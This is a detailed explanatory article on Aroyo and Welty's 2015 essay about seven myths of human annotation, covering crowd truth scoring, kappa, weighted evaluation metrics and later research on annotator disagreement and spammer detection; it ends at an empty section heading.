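# "Truth Is a Lie": Aroyo and Welty's Essay on Seven Myths of Human Annotation

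## The essay and the labelling practice it criticised

*Truth Is a Lie* (2015), by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, is a ten-page essay about the human labels that researchers use to train and test AI systems. To build software that finds drug side effects in medical articles, or mentions of terrorists in the news, a team first needs examples that people have labelled with the right answers. Aroyo and Welty argued that this practice, called human annotation, is based on the mistaken idea that every example has one correct label. They listed seven beliefs about annotation that they considered myths, most of them consequences of that idea, and proposed an alternative called "crowd truth".

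Aroyo and Welty published the essay in the spring 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, a publication of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The issue's theme, "Semantics for Big Data", came from a 2013 symposium of the same name, out of which the issue grew, according to Hitzler (2015), one of the issue's guest editors. The essay contains little new data. Aroyo and Welty drew on experiments they and their colleagues had published in 2013 and took most of their examples from a single project on medical text.

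Aroyo was then an associate professor of computer science at VU Amsterdam. Welty had left IBM for Google Research in New York the summer before. Both have since worked on evaluating Google's Gemini models, which relies partly on human judgments of the models' output. Aroyo is a senior research scientist and team lead at Google DeepMind and has led safety evaluations of Gemini, according to Google Research's profile *Lora Aroyo*. Welty is still at Google in New York and has contributed to the human evaluation of Gemini, according to Google Research's *Chris Welty*.

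### How researchers make and use a gold standard

An annotation is a label that a person, called an annotator, gives to an example such as a sentence or an image. A gold standard, or ground truth, is a set of examples whose labels researchers treat as correct. They use part of this set to train a program, which adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels. Then they run the program on examples it has not seen and count how often its outputs match those labels. In both steps the label defines the right answer, so a different answer is counted as wrong even if a reasonable reader might have given it too.

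Labelling work starts with guidelines, and *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard* (Aroyo and Welty, 2013) describes how experts usually write them. The experts begin with an intuition about the categories, label a few documents separately, compare the results, and make the wording more precise wherever they differed. They then repeat these steps. The whole process can take a year and many person-weeks.

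Annotators next learn the guidelines and divide up the examples. Labelling is slow and costly, so the great majority of examples, often more than 90 percent according to the essay, go to only one annotator. The rest go to all of them, so that the project can measure how well they agree. Projects that use crowd workers, who take small paid jobs through an online platform, tend to collect a few labels for each example. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) put the usual number at two to five, with a majority vote deciding the final label.

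Automatic Content Extraction (ACE), a research program that began in 1999, used the procedure at full scale, and Aroyo and Welty later took one of their complaints from its guidelines. ACE aimed to develop software that could find people, places and organisations in news text, along with the relations between them. *The Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) Program* (Doddington, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) describes how the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania produced the labels. The consortium employed annotators with a solid background in linguistics and trained them on formal guidelines, which distinguished 24 types and subtypes of relation, from "spouse" to "based in". A second annotator, typically more senior, reviewed each document's labels for consistency and accuracy. Different annotators also labelled 5 to 10 percent of the data from scratch, and the team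 compared the two versions, settled the discrepancies and computed an agreement score. The team encouraged regular discussion and "groupthink" among annotators, which Doddington and colleagues considered a good thing because they wanted everyone to treat the data alike.

Agreement still varied with the task. On the program's scoring scale, agreement between annotators of English text was 86 for entities and 35 for relations in 2002, and 88 and 52 in 2003. The consortium responded by redefining the tasks to make annotators more consistent. This was the normal response to a low score, and Aroyo and Welty later questioned it.

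### Cohen's kappa

Simple percentages overstate agreement, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. The usual remedy is a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, and Aroyo and Welty cite it when they define agreement as, roughly, the probability that two annotators agree, adjusted for chance. The formula is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of examples on which the two annotators gave the same label, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each labelled at random but kept their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

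Suppose that annotators A and B each read 100 sentences and decide whether the sentence expresses that a drug treats a disease.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A: no | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A and B agree on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 sentences, so p_o is 0.80. A answers yes 50 percent of the time and B 60 percent. By chance, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the sentences and no to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

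The correction matters most when one label is rare. If A and B each said yes to only ten sentences, and never to the same one, they would still agree on 80 of the 100, because both said no to those 80. But p_e would now be 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and kappa would drop to about −0.11. Kappa is one number for a whole set of examples, so it doesn't show which sentences the annotators disagreed on.

### From Machine Reading to Watson

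Aroyo and Welty came to study annotation through relation extraction, the task of deciding which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expresses between two marked terms. Their work began in the Machine Reading program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Strassel, Adams and colleagues (2010) wrote in *The DARPA Machine Reading Program* that its goal was to make the knowledge in the world's texts available in a form that machines could process, with little human intervention. Three teams built reading systems, while an evaluation team chose and annotated texts and wrote the tests. Relations were difficult for both software and annotators. In 2013 Aroyo and Welty wrote that programs for finding entities could be expected to score above 0.8 on the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false answers, but that relation extraction rarely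 scored above 0.5 on new text.

The medical side came from Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, which had beaten the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Welty was on Watson's technical leadership team. In 2012 and 2013, IBM gave Aroyo faculty awards for work on crowdsourcing the ground truth needed to adapt Watson to medicine.

In an earlier annotation task for medical relations, experts saw a sentence with one candidate relation and answered yes or no. Aroyo and Welty reported that setting up this task took eight months before kappa rose above 0.60, and that by then the instructions for five relations ran to ten pages. Experts had argued vehemently for one reading over another, and nobody was very happy with some of the compromises. The two researchers began to worry that demanding high agreement was making the task artificial.

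### The medical annotation task

They rebuilt it for crowd workers on the platform CrowdFlower. The relations came from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large medical vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine maintains, and the sentences came from Wikipedia's medical articles. They found promising sentences through distant supervision, which meant taking pairs of terms that UMLS already records as related and searching for sentences containing both. Such a sentence doesn't necessarily express the relation, so the workers had to judge whether it did. The workers could choose from twelve relations.

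| Relation | Meaning | Example given to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Treats | a drug's therapeutic use | penicillin treats infection |
| Prevents | a drug's preventative use | vitamin C prevents influenza |
| Diagnose | use of a test or drug to diagnose | the RINNE test diagnoses hearing loss |
| Causes | underlying reason for a symptom or disease | fever induces dizziness |
| Location | body part where a disorder appears | leukemia is found in the circulatory system |
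| Symptom | deviation from normal function that indicates disease | pain is a symptom of a broken arm |
| Manifestation | observation closely associated with a disorder | abdominal distention in liver failure |
| Contraindicates | condition that rules out a drug or treatment | obese patients should avoid danazol |
| Associated with | signs or findings that often appear together | smokers often have yellow teeth |
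| Side effect | secondary condition that results from a drug | antidepressants cause dryness in the eyes |
| Is a | one term is a more specific kind of the other | migraine is a kind of headache |
| Part of | anatomical or structural component | the left ventricle is part of the heart |

Workers could also choose NONE if the sentence did not relate the two terms, or OTHER if it related them in a way the twelve relations did not cover. They could select several relations at once, and had to indicate the words in the sentence that led to their choice. The instructions consisted of two sentences plus a definition and an example for each relation. Workers did not see which relation UMLS recorded for the pair, because the experts in the earlier task had tended to choose that relation even where the sentence did not express it.

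One sentence described methylergometrine, a drug that constricts blood vessels, as used "to prevent or control excessive bleeding". The marked terms were the drug and "bleeding". Eight workers ticked "treats", five ticked "prevents", two each ticked "causes" and "location", and one each ticked "diagnose" and "symptom". These 19 ticks came from no more than 15 people, so some chose more than one relation. A conventional gold standard would record only "treats", or a yes or no to a single relation, and discard the rest.

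Aroyo and Welty revised the design several times. At first the menu included inverses, such as "treated by" beside "treats", and weaker versions, such as "may treat". Workers mixed these up so often that Aroyo and Welty removed them, which eliminated a good deal of uninteresting disagreement. For the final runs they added four relations ("side effect", "associated with", "part of" and "is a"), partly to keep workers from falling back on OTHER and partly to allow more disagreement. They saw disagreement with every menu they tried, but acknowledged that the results depended on the menu to a degree they found hard to quantify. A count of disagreements from this task therefore reflects the list of options as well as the sentences.

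The final runs covered three batches of 30 sentences, with 15 workers on each sentence. The batches were small because an earlier one of 140 sentences had run for about two weeks without finishing. Two expert annotators did the same task for comparison. Dumitrache and colleagues later used the same twelve relations, again with 15 workers per sentence, on 3,984 sentences from medical paper abstracts, but at the time of the essay the evidence on medical relations came from the smaller runs.

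### The seven myths and the thesis behind them

Aroyo and Welty allowed that each of the seven has some basis in fact but thought that people had stretched it far beyond that basis. In the essay's order, the beliefs they rejected are:

1. One truth: every example has one correct interpretation.
2. Disagreement is bad: differences between annotators lower the quality of the data, so a project should avoid or reduce them.
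3. Detailed guidelines help: where a kind of case keeps causing disagreement, more instructions will fix it.
4. One is enough: a single annotator suffices for most examples.
5. Experts are better: people who know the subject give better labels.
6. All examples are created equal: each example counts the same, and an answer either matches its label or does not.
7. Once done, forever valid: researchers can go on using a finished set of labels without updating it.

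Aroyo and Welty's list rests on a sweeping thesis that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and has most to do with agreement and consensus. Their proposal for annotation is more modest. They held that human interpretation is subjective, and that many people's labels for the same example together give a useful picture of the range of reasonable readings. Crowd truth therefore keeps the full spread of a crowd's choices for each sentence, including the five votes for "prevents". Aroyo and Welty had developed this approach mainly on medical sentences, but they expected it to work for images, audio, video and sensor data too.

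## One correct answer, disagreement and detailed guidelines

The first three myths build on each other. If every example has exactly one correct label, at least one annotator is wrong whenever two disagree. Disagreement would then measure error, and better instructions could reduce it. Aroyo and Welty disputed each step, mostly by citing single sentences from their medical task and from ACE.

### Cause or side effect

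Aroyo and Welty argued against the idea of one correct answer with a sentence about gadolinium agents, which doctors inject to make MRI scans clearer. According to the sentence, agents "used for patients with severe renal failure" show signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, a disease that hardens the skin. Some annotators labelled the relation between the drug and the disease "causes", and others chose "side effect".

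Aroyo and Welty defined a cause as strictly sufficient for its effect, and a side effect as a condition that may arise from a drug. It is unclear from the sentence which relation holds. They reported that most experts could not tell either, and concluded that the correct reading is "a matter of opinion". They gave no vote counts for this sentence.

Aroyo and Welty's argument requires that both labels look reasonable on a close reading and that expertise doesn't decide between them. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because annotators could choose differently out of haste or ignorance. The important part of the evidence is therefore that the experts couldn't tell the relations apart.

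### What disagreement can indicate

For the second myth, Aroyo and Welty compared two sentences about antibiotics and typhus. The first reads "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus", and every annotator chose "treats". The second describes the use of the insecticide DDT during World War II against the insects that carry typhus, "with antibiotics in short supply". Annotators disagreed a lot about this one. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise a shortage would be no reason to go after the insects, but a quicker reader finds no clear relation between the two terms. Aroyo and Welty took the contrast between the two sentences as a sign that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it shows which sentences express a relation clearly.

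Two hand-picked sentences illustrate the idea but can't show how often it holds. Aroyo and Welty also allowed that disagreement may come from a vague relation or a worker doing a bad job. The source of the disagreement can't be identified from a low agreement score.

Their 2013 report contains a more direct check, in which two expert judges decided which of the crowd's answers were reasonable readings. For the methylergometrine sentence, the judges accepted "treats" and "prevents" but rejected "diagnose", "causes", "location" and "symptom", which had received six of the 19 ticks. So the judges considered about a third of the crowd's choices mistakes, and the disagreement worth keeping was the eight-to-five split between "treats" and "prevents". The judges also thought the sentence expressed "prevents" as clearly as "treats", so even those two counts did not measure how good each reading was.

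### Guidelines that force an answer

Aroyo and Welty accepted that adding rules for disputed cases removes disagreement, but denied that it improves the labels. Their example is a rule in ACE's 2002 guidelines that "geographic relations are assumed to be static". The guidelines applied it to a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital", and told annotators to label her as located in the capital. On one clear reading, she has just left it. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with each other, but the label remains doubtful.

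Aroyo and Welty had collected similar rules from other projects in 2013. One set of guidelines required annotators to mark "Mary will meet the president tomorrow" as a firm belief rather than an intention, while acknowledging that other interpretations were arguable. Another, for a task on attacks and bombings, restricted locations to countries even where the text named a more specific place, such as the Pentagon. Aroyo and Welty called this "perfuming" the annotation process. They had done much the same in the ten pages of instructions for their earlier expert task.

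Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a more extreme case from an older methodological paper. Researchers at UCLA classified television programmes by their violence and concentrated on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

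Still, instructions sometimes help. In an example from the 2013 report, lay workers at first misunderstood "diagnose", which in the medical task meant using a drug or test to confirm a disease. After Aroyo and Welty added a short definition and an example for each relation, the crowd's answers agreed with the experts'.

Aroyo and Welty's argument against the third myth is therefore more convincing when applied to rules that dictate an answer in doubtful cases than to detail in general. They did not compare the quality of labels produced under long and short guidelines in either work, so their claim that long ones don't improve quality rests on examples. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions and practice rounds, without trying to define vague concepts exhaustively.

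### Several readings, or no truth at all

These examples support the claim that some sentences have more than one reasonable reading and that a single label hides this. The claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" goes much further. Aroyo and Welty even wrote that "there is more than one truth for every example", which is hard to reconcile with their own typhus sentence, on which everyone agreed.

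It is also hard to reconcile with what they wrote about mistakes. One of their examples is a sentence about the first physician to identify "the relationship between" haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, the joint damage it causes. Medical experts labelled the relation "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the arthropathy. Aroyo and Welty counted this label as an error, since the sentence mentions only a relationship. But if truth is a matter of consensus, it isn't obvious why the sentence's literal meaning should override the experts' consensus.

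A case in the 2013 report is awkward for a relativist who answers that the crowd, which read the sentence literally, sets the standard. In a sentence about bacteria that cause pneumonia, twelve of fifteen workers chose "causes" for the marked terms "pneumonia" and "Streptococcus". The judges ruled this wrong because the sentence connects Streptococcus to a second, unmarked mention of pneumonia. Aroyo and Welty thought the workers' reading was defensible, but they still reported the answer as an error, which it could not be if the crowd's consensus were the truth.

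Aroyo and Welty's treatment of low-quality workers fits relativism better. Their label covered workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker, so the test depends only on agreement. But the reason for removing these workers is that they click at random or misunderstand the task, and a careful reader who alone noticed something would fail the same test.

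Crowd truth doesn't depend on the stronger thesis that a sentence can have more than one correct reading. Knowing that eight people chose "treats" and five chose "prevents" is useful even if the sentence has only one correct reading that is difficult to find.

### Badly drawn categories

The gadolinium sentence is weak support even for the modest thesis. Aroyo and Welty conceded that "causes" may include "side effect", in which case, they wrote, "this isn't disagreement at all". Since a side effect is something a drug causes, two annotators could understand the sentence in the same way and still choose different labels. The definitions given to workers make this more likely, because they don't mention strict sufficiency and the gadolinium sentence fits the wording for either relation.

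Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, found the same problem in labels for sexist posts. They drew 100 posts with annotator disagreement from each of two existing datasets and had an expert decide whether the minority's label was justified. In the dataset of posts from Gab and Reddit, which has eleven detailed categories of sexism, the expert considered 76 percent of the disagreements valid. Most of these arose because annotators had to pick one category for a post that fitted several, as when a post is dehumanising and also contains a gendered slur. Pandya and colleagues warned that detailed labels are useful only if people can tell them apart.

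When categories overlap, a team can merge them or let annotators choose both, and there may well still be a single correct answer. The DDT sentence is a better example for Aroyo and Welty because neither fix works on it. However carefully a team defines "treats", its guideline still has to say whether annotators should label what a reader can infer or only what the text states, and both are reasonable tasks.

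### Separating error from variation

The expert in Pandya and colleagues' study attributed the other 24 percent of those disagreements to noise, meaning mistakes, inattention or misunderstanding. In the second dataset, of Twitter posts, the share was 31 percent. The most serious practical objection to treating disagreement as information is that a lot of it is error. Kraus and Kroll accordingly reject the view that every response to a subjective task is equally valid.

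One way to tell the two apart is to ask annotators to reconsider their labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 combinations of label and explanation, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if no annotator who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

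By this test, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, counting each different label once per pair. Agreement, measured with a relative of kappa for larger groups, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels that the annotators who gave them still accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some increase was expected, since both steps remove contested labels. The average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 under the first check and to 1.28 under the second, so some pairs still had more than one label that people were prepared to defend, which is more telling than the rise in agreement.

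Whether a label counted as an error or as valid variation depended on who judged it. In one pair, the first statement gives a newspaper's price for preprints as possibly "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction and later rejected the label, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. The proportions also can't be generalised to other data, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their pairs from a collection chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

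Two studies from 2026 used the same data to look for stable differences between annotators, which random error would not produce. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, modelled the chance that one person, the judge, accepts a label that another, the labeller, has given to an item:

logit P(accept) = α + labeller + judge + item + (labeller × judge)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α sets the overall level, an acceptance rate of about 90 percent. Each other term raises or lowers the odds for a particular person, item or pairing. If there were one shared truth and items differed only in difficulty, the item term should vary far more than the rest. If people read items in different but consistent ways, the terms for people and pairings should vary a lot too. Chew and colleagues estimated the following spreads.

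| Term | What it captures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | how readily a person accepts labels in general | 1.08 |
| Item | how readily people accept labels for this pair of statements | 0.97 |
| Labeller × judge | how readily one person accepts another's labels in particular | 0.48 |
| Labeller | how acceptable a person's labels are in general | 0.13 |

Chew and colleagues concluded that the task is closer to one with individual truths than to one with a single shared truth. The evidence is fairly thin. The largest term may only mean that some judges are stricter than others, which is compatible with a single truth. The pairings are better evidence of shared readings, but there are only sixteen, from four people, and they include each person judging their own labels. Chew and colleagues cautioned that the pattern does not prove "epistemic pluralism", the existence of several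 legitimate views of what is true. Two annotators may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut or learned from the same examples.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether a program could recognise the four annotators from their labels and explanations. After the researchers removed much of the content of the statements, the program identified the right person 57.3 percent of the time from a single response, where guessing would give 25 percent. With averages over 50 responses, it reached 96.4 percent. The annotators clearly had stable habits. For example, one most often chose "neither" and another "contradiction". But the program also had access to their writing style, and a person can be consistently wrong. Stability rules out pure chance as an explanation, but it doesn't show that each annotator's reading is legitimate.

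### Where one correct answer remains

How much of the disagreement is error also depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll distinguish three types. In the first, annotators report something anyone can observe, such as how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, so a different answer is a mistake. In the second, they look for a pattern that guidelines can describe well, but some cases remain doubtful, as when an image is unclear. In the third, such as recognising sexist language, they have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs, and researchers should expect a range of answers. Medical relation extraction seems to belong to the second type, which is why its disagreements mix ambiguity and error.

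Aroyo and Welty exempted mathematics from their thesis, and the exemption has become more important since 2015 because much of the testing of language models now uses maths problems with checkable answers and programming tasks that a computer scores by running the code. An answer key can contain mistakes, but people correct them rather than keep them as alternative views. Competent people still disagree about whether a proof is elegant or a program is easy to read.

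### From ambiguous text to differing people

Later researchers have mostly cited the essay for its modest thesis. Pandya and colleagues cite it among criticisms of the single, definitive gold label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite it as evidence of "human label variation", Barbara Plank's 2022 term for cases in which annotators have valid reasons to label the same item differently. Chen and colleagues cite it similarly. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) cite it for the claim that natural language is "inherently subjective", which is closer to the strong thesis. In their method, a model declines to answer when its confidence in each label differs too much from the share of a crowd that would probably choose that label.

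Chew and colleagues cite the essay when discussing hate speech and toxicity, where they attribute disagreement to differences in annotators' experiences and values. The typhus sentence was a different case because its text was ambiguous, and any reader could come to see both readings. An insult or a joke about women may be clear, and people may still disagree about whether it is acceptable. In Pandya and colleagues' Twitter data, one source of valid disagreement was compliments that compared women to delicate flowers, which some people take as praise and others as sexism. Rewording the post would not remove this kind of disagreement, and the result depends on who does the labelling.

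Perspectivism starts from this idea. Its supporters want datasets for subjective tasks to preserve annotators' different points of view. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) made the argument more political. They argued that majority voting silences minorities, and cited a study in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14 percent of decisions about toxic content. They also reported that some workers guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay, so high agreement can result from working conditions. Munir and colleagues selected papers with search terms that included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivis*", so their review can't show how common these views are in the field. Their reference list includes later work by Aroyo but not the 2015 essay, which suggests that the idea is now discussed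 without reference to it.

That later work is DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued that much safety research had neglected how perceptions of safety vary between populations, and they recruited a large, demographically diverse group of raters to study this. One part of the dataset contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, these conversations were judged by 173 raters from the United States and India, balanced by country and gender, with an average of about 72 responses per question. The dataset also records each rater's age group and education. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) reports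 that the ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy, and that the designers treated differences between raters as diversity instead of bias.

In one conversation, a person has twice assured the chatbot that they are fine, and it replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to say whether they perceived the reply as unsafe for any reason, and could answer yes, no or unsure. The reply is hard to misread, so if raters disagree, it is probably because they have different ideas of what is harmful. But the question also told them to consider false claims and conspiracy theories, along with slurs and unsafe advice. Two raters who disagree about whether a remark is offensive may both have a point, but a rater who misses a false medical claim has made a mistake. An overall answer of "no" doesn't show whether the rater found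 a remark inoffensive or failed to notice a false claim.

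## Turning disagreement into scores

In most evaluations, a mistake on a disputed example lowers a program's score as much as one on an easy example. This practice underlies the sixth myth, that all examples count equally. Aroyo and Welty objected that annotators who answer yes or no cannot indicate that a relation holds only partly, or that the sentence expresses it unclearly.

Aroyo and Welty preferred to give many people a simple choice and derive a grade from how much they disagree. They rejected having each annotator choose a grade, such as high, medium or low, because people are bad at using such scales uniformly. Of the two sentences about antibiotics and typhus, the one everyone labelled "treats" would then count for more in training and testing than the one about DDT.

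### From ticks to a sentence-relation score

The calculation turns each worker's answer into a list of 14 numbers, one for each of the twelve relations plus NONE and OTHER. A ticked option gets a 1 and every other option a 0. Adding up all the workers' lists gives the sentence vector, which holds the number of ticks for each option. The sentence-relation score is the cosine of the angle between this vector and one with a 1 for the relation in question and 0 everywhere else. In practice, this means:

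score = ticks for the relation / √(sum of the squared ticks for every option)

The score is 1 if workers ticked only that relation and 0 if nobody ticked it. Aroyo and Welty defined a sentence's clarity as its highest score. They printed the vectors of 20 sentences, including these three:

| Sentence | Ticks | Calculation | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 735 | symptom 13 | 13 / √169 | 1.00 |
| 738 | is a 8, causes 2, manifestation 1, side effect 1, part of 1 | 8 / √71 | 0.95 |
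| 736 | OTHER 4, NONE 3, causes 2, symptom 2, associated with 1 | 4 / √34 | 0.69 |

The essay gives sentence 736 a clarity of 0.61, but its vector gives 0.69. None of the 20 vectors produces 0.61, so Aroyo and Welty didn't copy the figure from the wrong row. The sentence is unclear on either figure. A bigger problem is that its highest score is for OTHER. The four workers who ticked OTHER may have had four different relations in mind, so the score may not reflect agreement. The highest score among the twelve named relations is 2 / √34, or 0.34.

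The squaring also gives extra weight to the leading option. In sentence 738, "is a" received 8 of the 13 ticks, or 62 percent, but its score is 0.95. Aroyo and Welty treated the score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation, but the formula does not ensure that 95 percent of sentences with a score of 0.95 express it.

The methylergometrine sentence got eight ticks for "treats" and five for "prevents", and its scores for the two relations are 0.80 and 0.50. Dumitrache and colleagues needed yes-or-no labels to train a program on their larger set of medical sentences, and they found that a cut-off of 0.5 worked best. Both relations would pass that cut-off, though "prevents" would only just do so.

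The result depends on the formula. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) replaced the cosine with the share of workers who ticked the option, giving more weight to workers with higher quality scores. If 15 equally reliable workers had labelled the methylergometrine sentence, "treats" would now score 0.53 and "prevents" 0.33, and the same cut-off would remove "prevents".

### Sentences, relations and workers

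To trace the source of a disagreement, Aroyo and Welty used the "triangle of reference", a model of meaning that C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards published in 1923. Its corners are a sign, the thing it refers to and the person who interprets it. In the medical task these are the sentence, the relation and the worker, and any of them can cause disagreement. If a sentence is vague, most of the people who read it disagree about it. A careless worker disagrees with others on many sentences, and a poorly defined relation causes disagreement wherever it might apply. Researchers can look for these patterns because each worker labels several sentences and each sentence goes to several workers.

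Aroyo and Welty therefore scored relations too. The similarity of two relations is the probability that workers choose one for a sentence, given that they chose the other. A high value suggests that people confuse the two or that the categories overlap, as "causes" and "side effect" may do. A relation's clarity is its highest score on any sentence. Across the 20 printed sentences, clarity is 1.00 for "symptom" but only 0.43 for "manifestation". The low score fits Aroyo and Welty's report that they could find no examples of "manifestation" in medical texts, despite its precise definition. They suggested that a program may be unable to learn such a relation from text.

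Aroyo and Welty expected the same scores to work for other material, such as the main colours in an image. Most of the work would be choosing the options, which have to be the same for every example and few enough that people's answers overlap. For a task on where events took place, they and their colleagues sorted the workers' answers into continents, countries and cities. Without a common set of options, they could not have computed averages across sentences.

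### Weighted precision and recall

Precision is the share of a program's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of positive examples that it finds. Dumitrache and colleagues built the remedy for myth six into both measures. Writing s for a sentence's score on the relation being tested, they defined:

weighted precision = Σ s (true positives) / [Σ s (true positives) + Σ (1 − s) (false positives)]

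weighted recall = Σ s (true positives) / [Σ s (true positives) + Σ s (false negatives)]

Suppose a program labels three sentences "treats". It is right about two, which have crowd scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and wrong about one, which has a score of 0.4. It also misses a fourth sentence, which has a score of 0.5. Ordinary precision and recall are both 0.67. Weighted precision is 1.5 / (1.5 + (1 − 0.4)) = 0.71, and weighted recall is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. The two mistakes count for less because the crowd was unsure about those sentences.

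In their 2013 report, Aroyo and Welty warned that accepting a wider range of labels makes it easier for a system to count as correct. Weighting had a similar effect, raising the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, for every program that Dumitrache and colleagues tested. A weighted result therefore can't be compared with an unweighted one from another study.

Comparisons within a study can also be skewed, because the weights come from the crowd and one of the programs had learned from the same crowd's labels. For "causes", that program's lead over one trained on experts' labels grew from 0.004 to 0.029 with weighting. For "treats", however, its lead shrank slightly, from 0.022 to 0.019. (One printed result must be a mistake. For a program trained on single workers' labels for "causes", the weighted F-measure appears as 0.658, but the precision and recall beside it give 0.51.)

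The weighted measures still need a yes-or-no label for every test sentence. Dumitrache and colleagues removed 32 sentences for "causes" and 15 for "treats" because their own team couldn't agree on a label. They acknowledged that this was a disadvantage for a method designed to handle such cases.

### Dissenters and spammers

The worker scores are the most awkward part of crowd truth, because they measure quality by agreement. Aroyo and Welty compared each worker's answers with the summed answers of everyone else on the same sentences. On sentence 738, a worker who ticked only "is a" would get 7 / √56, or 0.94, and one who ticked only "part of" would get 0. They left out the least clear sentences so that workers weren't marked down for being given a batch with many of them. They also measured how well each worker agreed with each other worker. Workers failed only if they did badly on both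 measures, which gave some protection to a minority whose members agreed with each other.

*CrowdTruth 2.0* made the scores depend on one another. Disagreement about an ambiguous sentence now lowers a worker's score less, and a poor worker's answers do less to make a sentence look ambiguous. The program starts with every quality score at 1 and recalculates them all until they settle. But a worker's quality is now their average agreement with the other workers multiplied by their agreement with the crowd as a whole, which weakens the protection for workers in the minority.

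Suppose 15 workers label the same sentences, and 12 always choose one relation while three always choose another. A member of the minority agrees with 2 of the 14 other workers, which gives 0.14, and scores 2 / √148, or 0.16, against the rest of the crowd. Multiplying the two gives 0.02, compared with 0.76 for a member of the majority. In later rounds the program weights workers by these scores, so the minority counts for even less. Dumitrache and colleagues described agreement between workers as useful for identifying "communities of thought", but in this example the members of a three-person community end up with scores near zero.

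It is also unclear how well the original scores found spammers, workers who click through a task without doing it properly. Aroyo and Welty wrote that the scores were "more than 90 percent effective" at identifying low-quality workers, citing their 2013 paper with Guillermo Soberón and others. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) takes a different figure from the same paper, an accuracy of 0.88 at removing spammers. The second figure is more useful because it names the measure, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many workers were spammers. If 15 percent were, a researcher who removed nobody would be 85 percent accurate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the 2013 data were no longer available.

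Fleisig and colleagues ran their own test on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. One was DICES-350, a part of the DICES safety data in which 123 raters, 19 of them spammers, each judged the same 350 items. The other was a survey in which 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their work. The team ranked everyone by CrowdTruth's worker score, by average kappa, and by MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer. They then removed the lowest-ranked people, a few more at a time.

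On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE were more accurate than that baseline as long as they removed fewer than 10 percent of the raters, but CrowdTruth quickly fell below it. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of labels more than the other methods did. On DICES-350, the average ratings left after its removals moved away from those of the genuine raters fastest.

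The likely reason is that CrowdTruth is built on the assumption that spammers answer erratically. Most of the real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this weakness with artificial spammers. CrowdTruth was good at detecting those who answered at random, but it did not detect those who always gave the most common answer, because they agreed with many other annotators.

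The test used only two datasets, and its lists of spammers may contain mistakes. Both tasks were also fairly subjective, and random clicking may be easier to spot in the medical task, which had fourteen options. But keeping minority views matters most in subjective tasks. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 percent of annotators on the basis of their labels, and using other evidence, such as the time they spent or their answers to test questions. In the medical task, workers had to mark the words that were the reason for their choice, which could have provided such evidence.

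### One hidden true label

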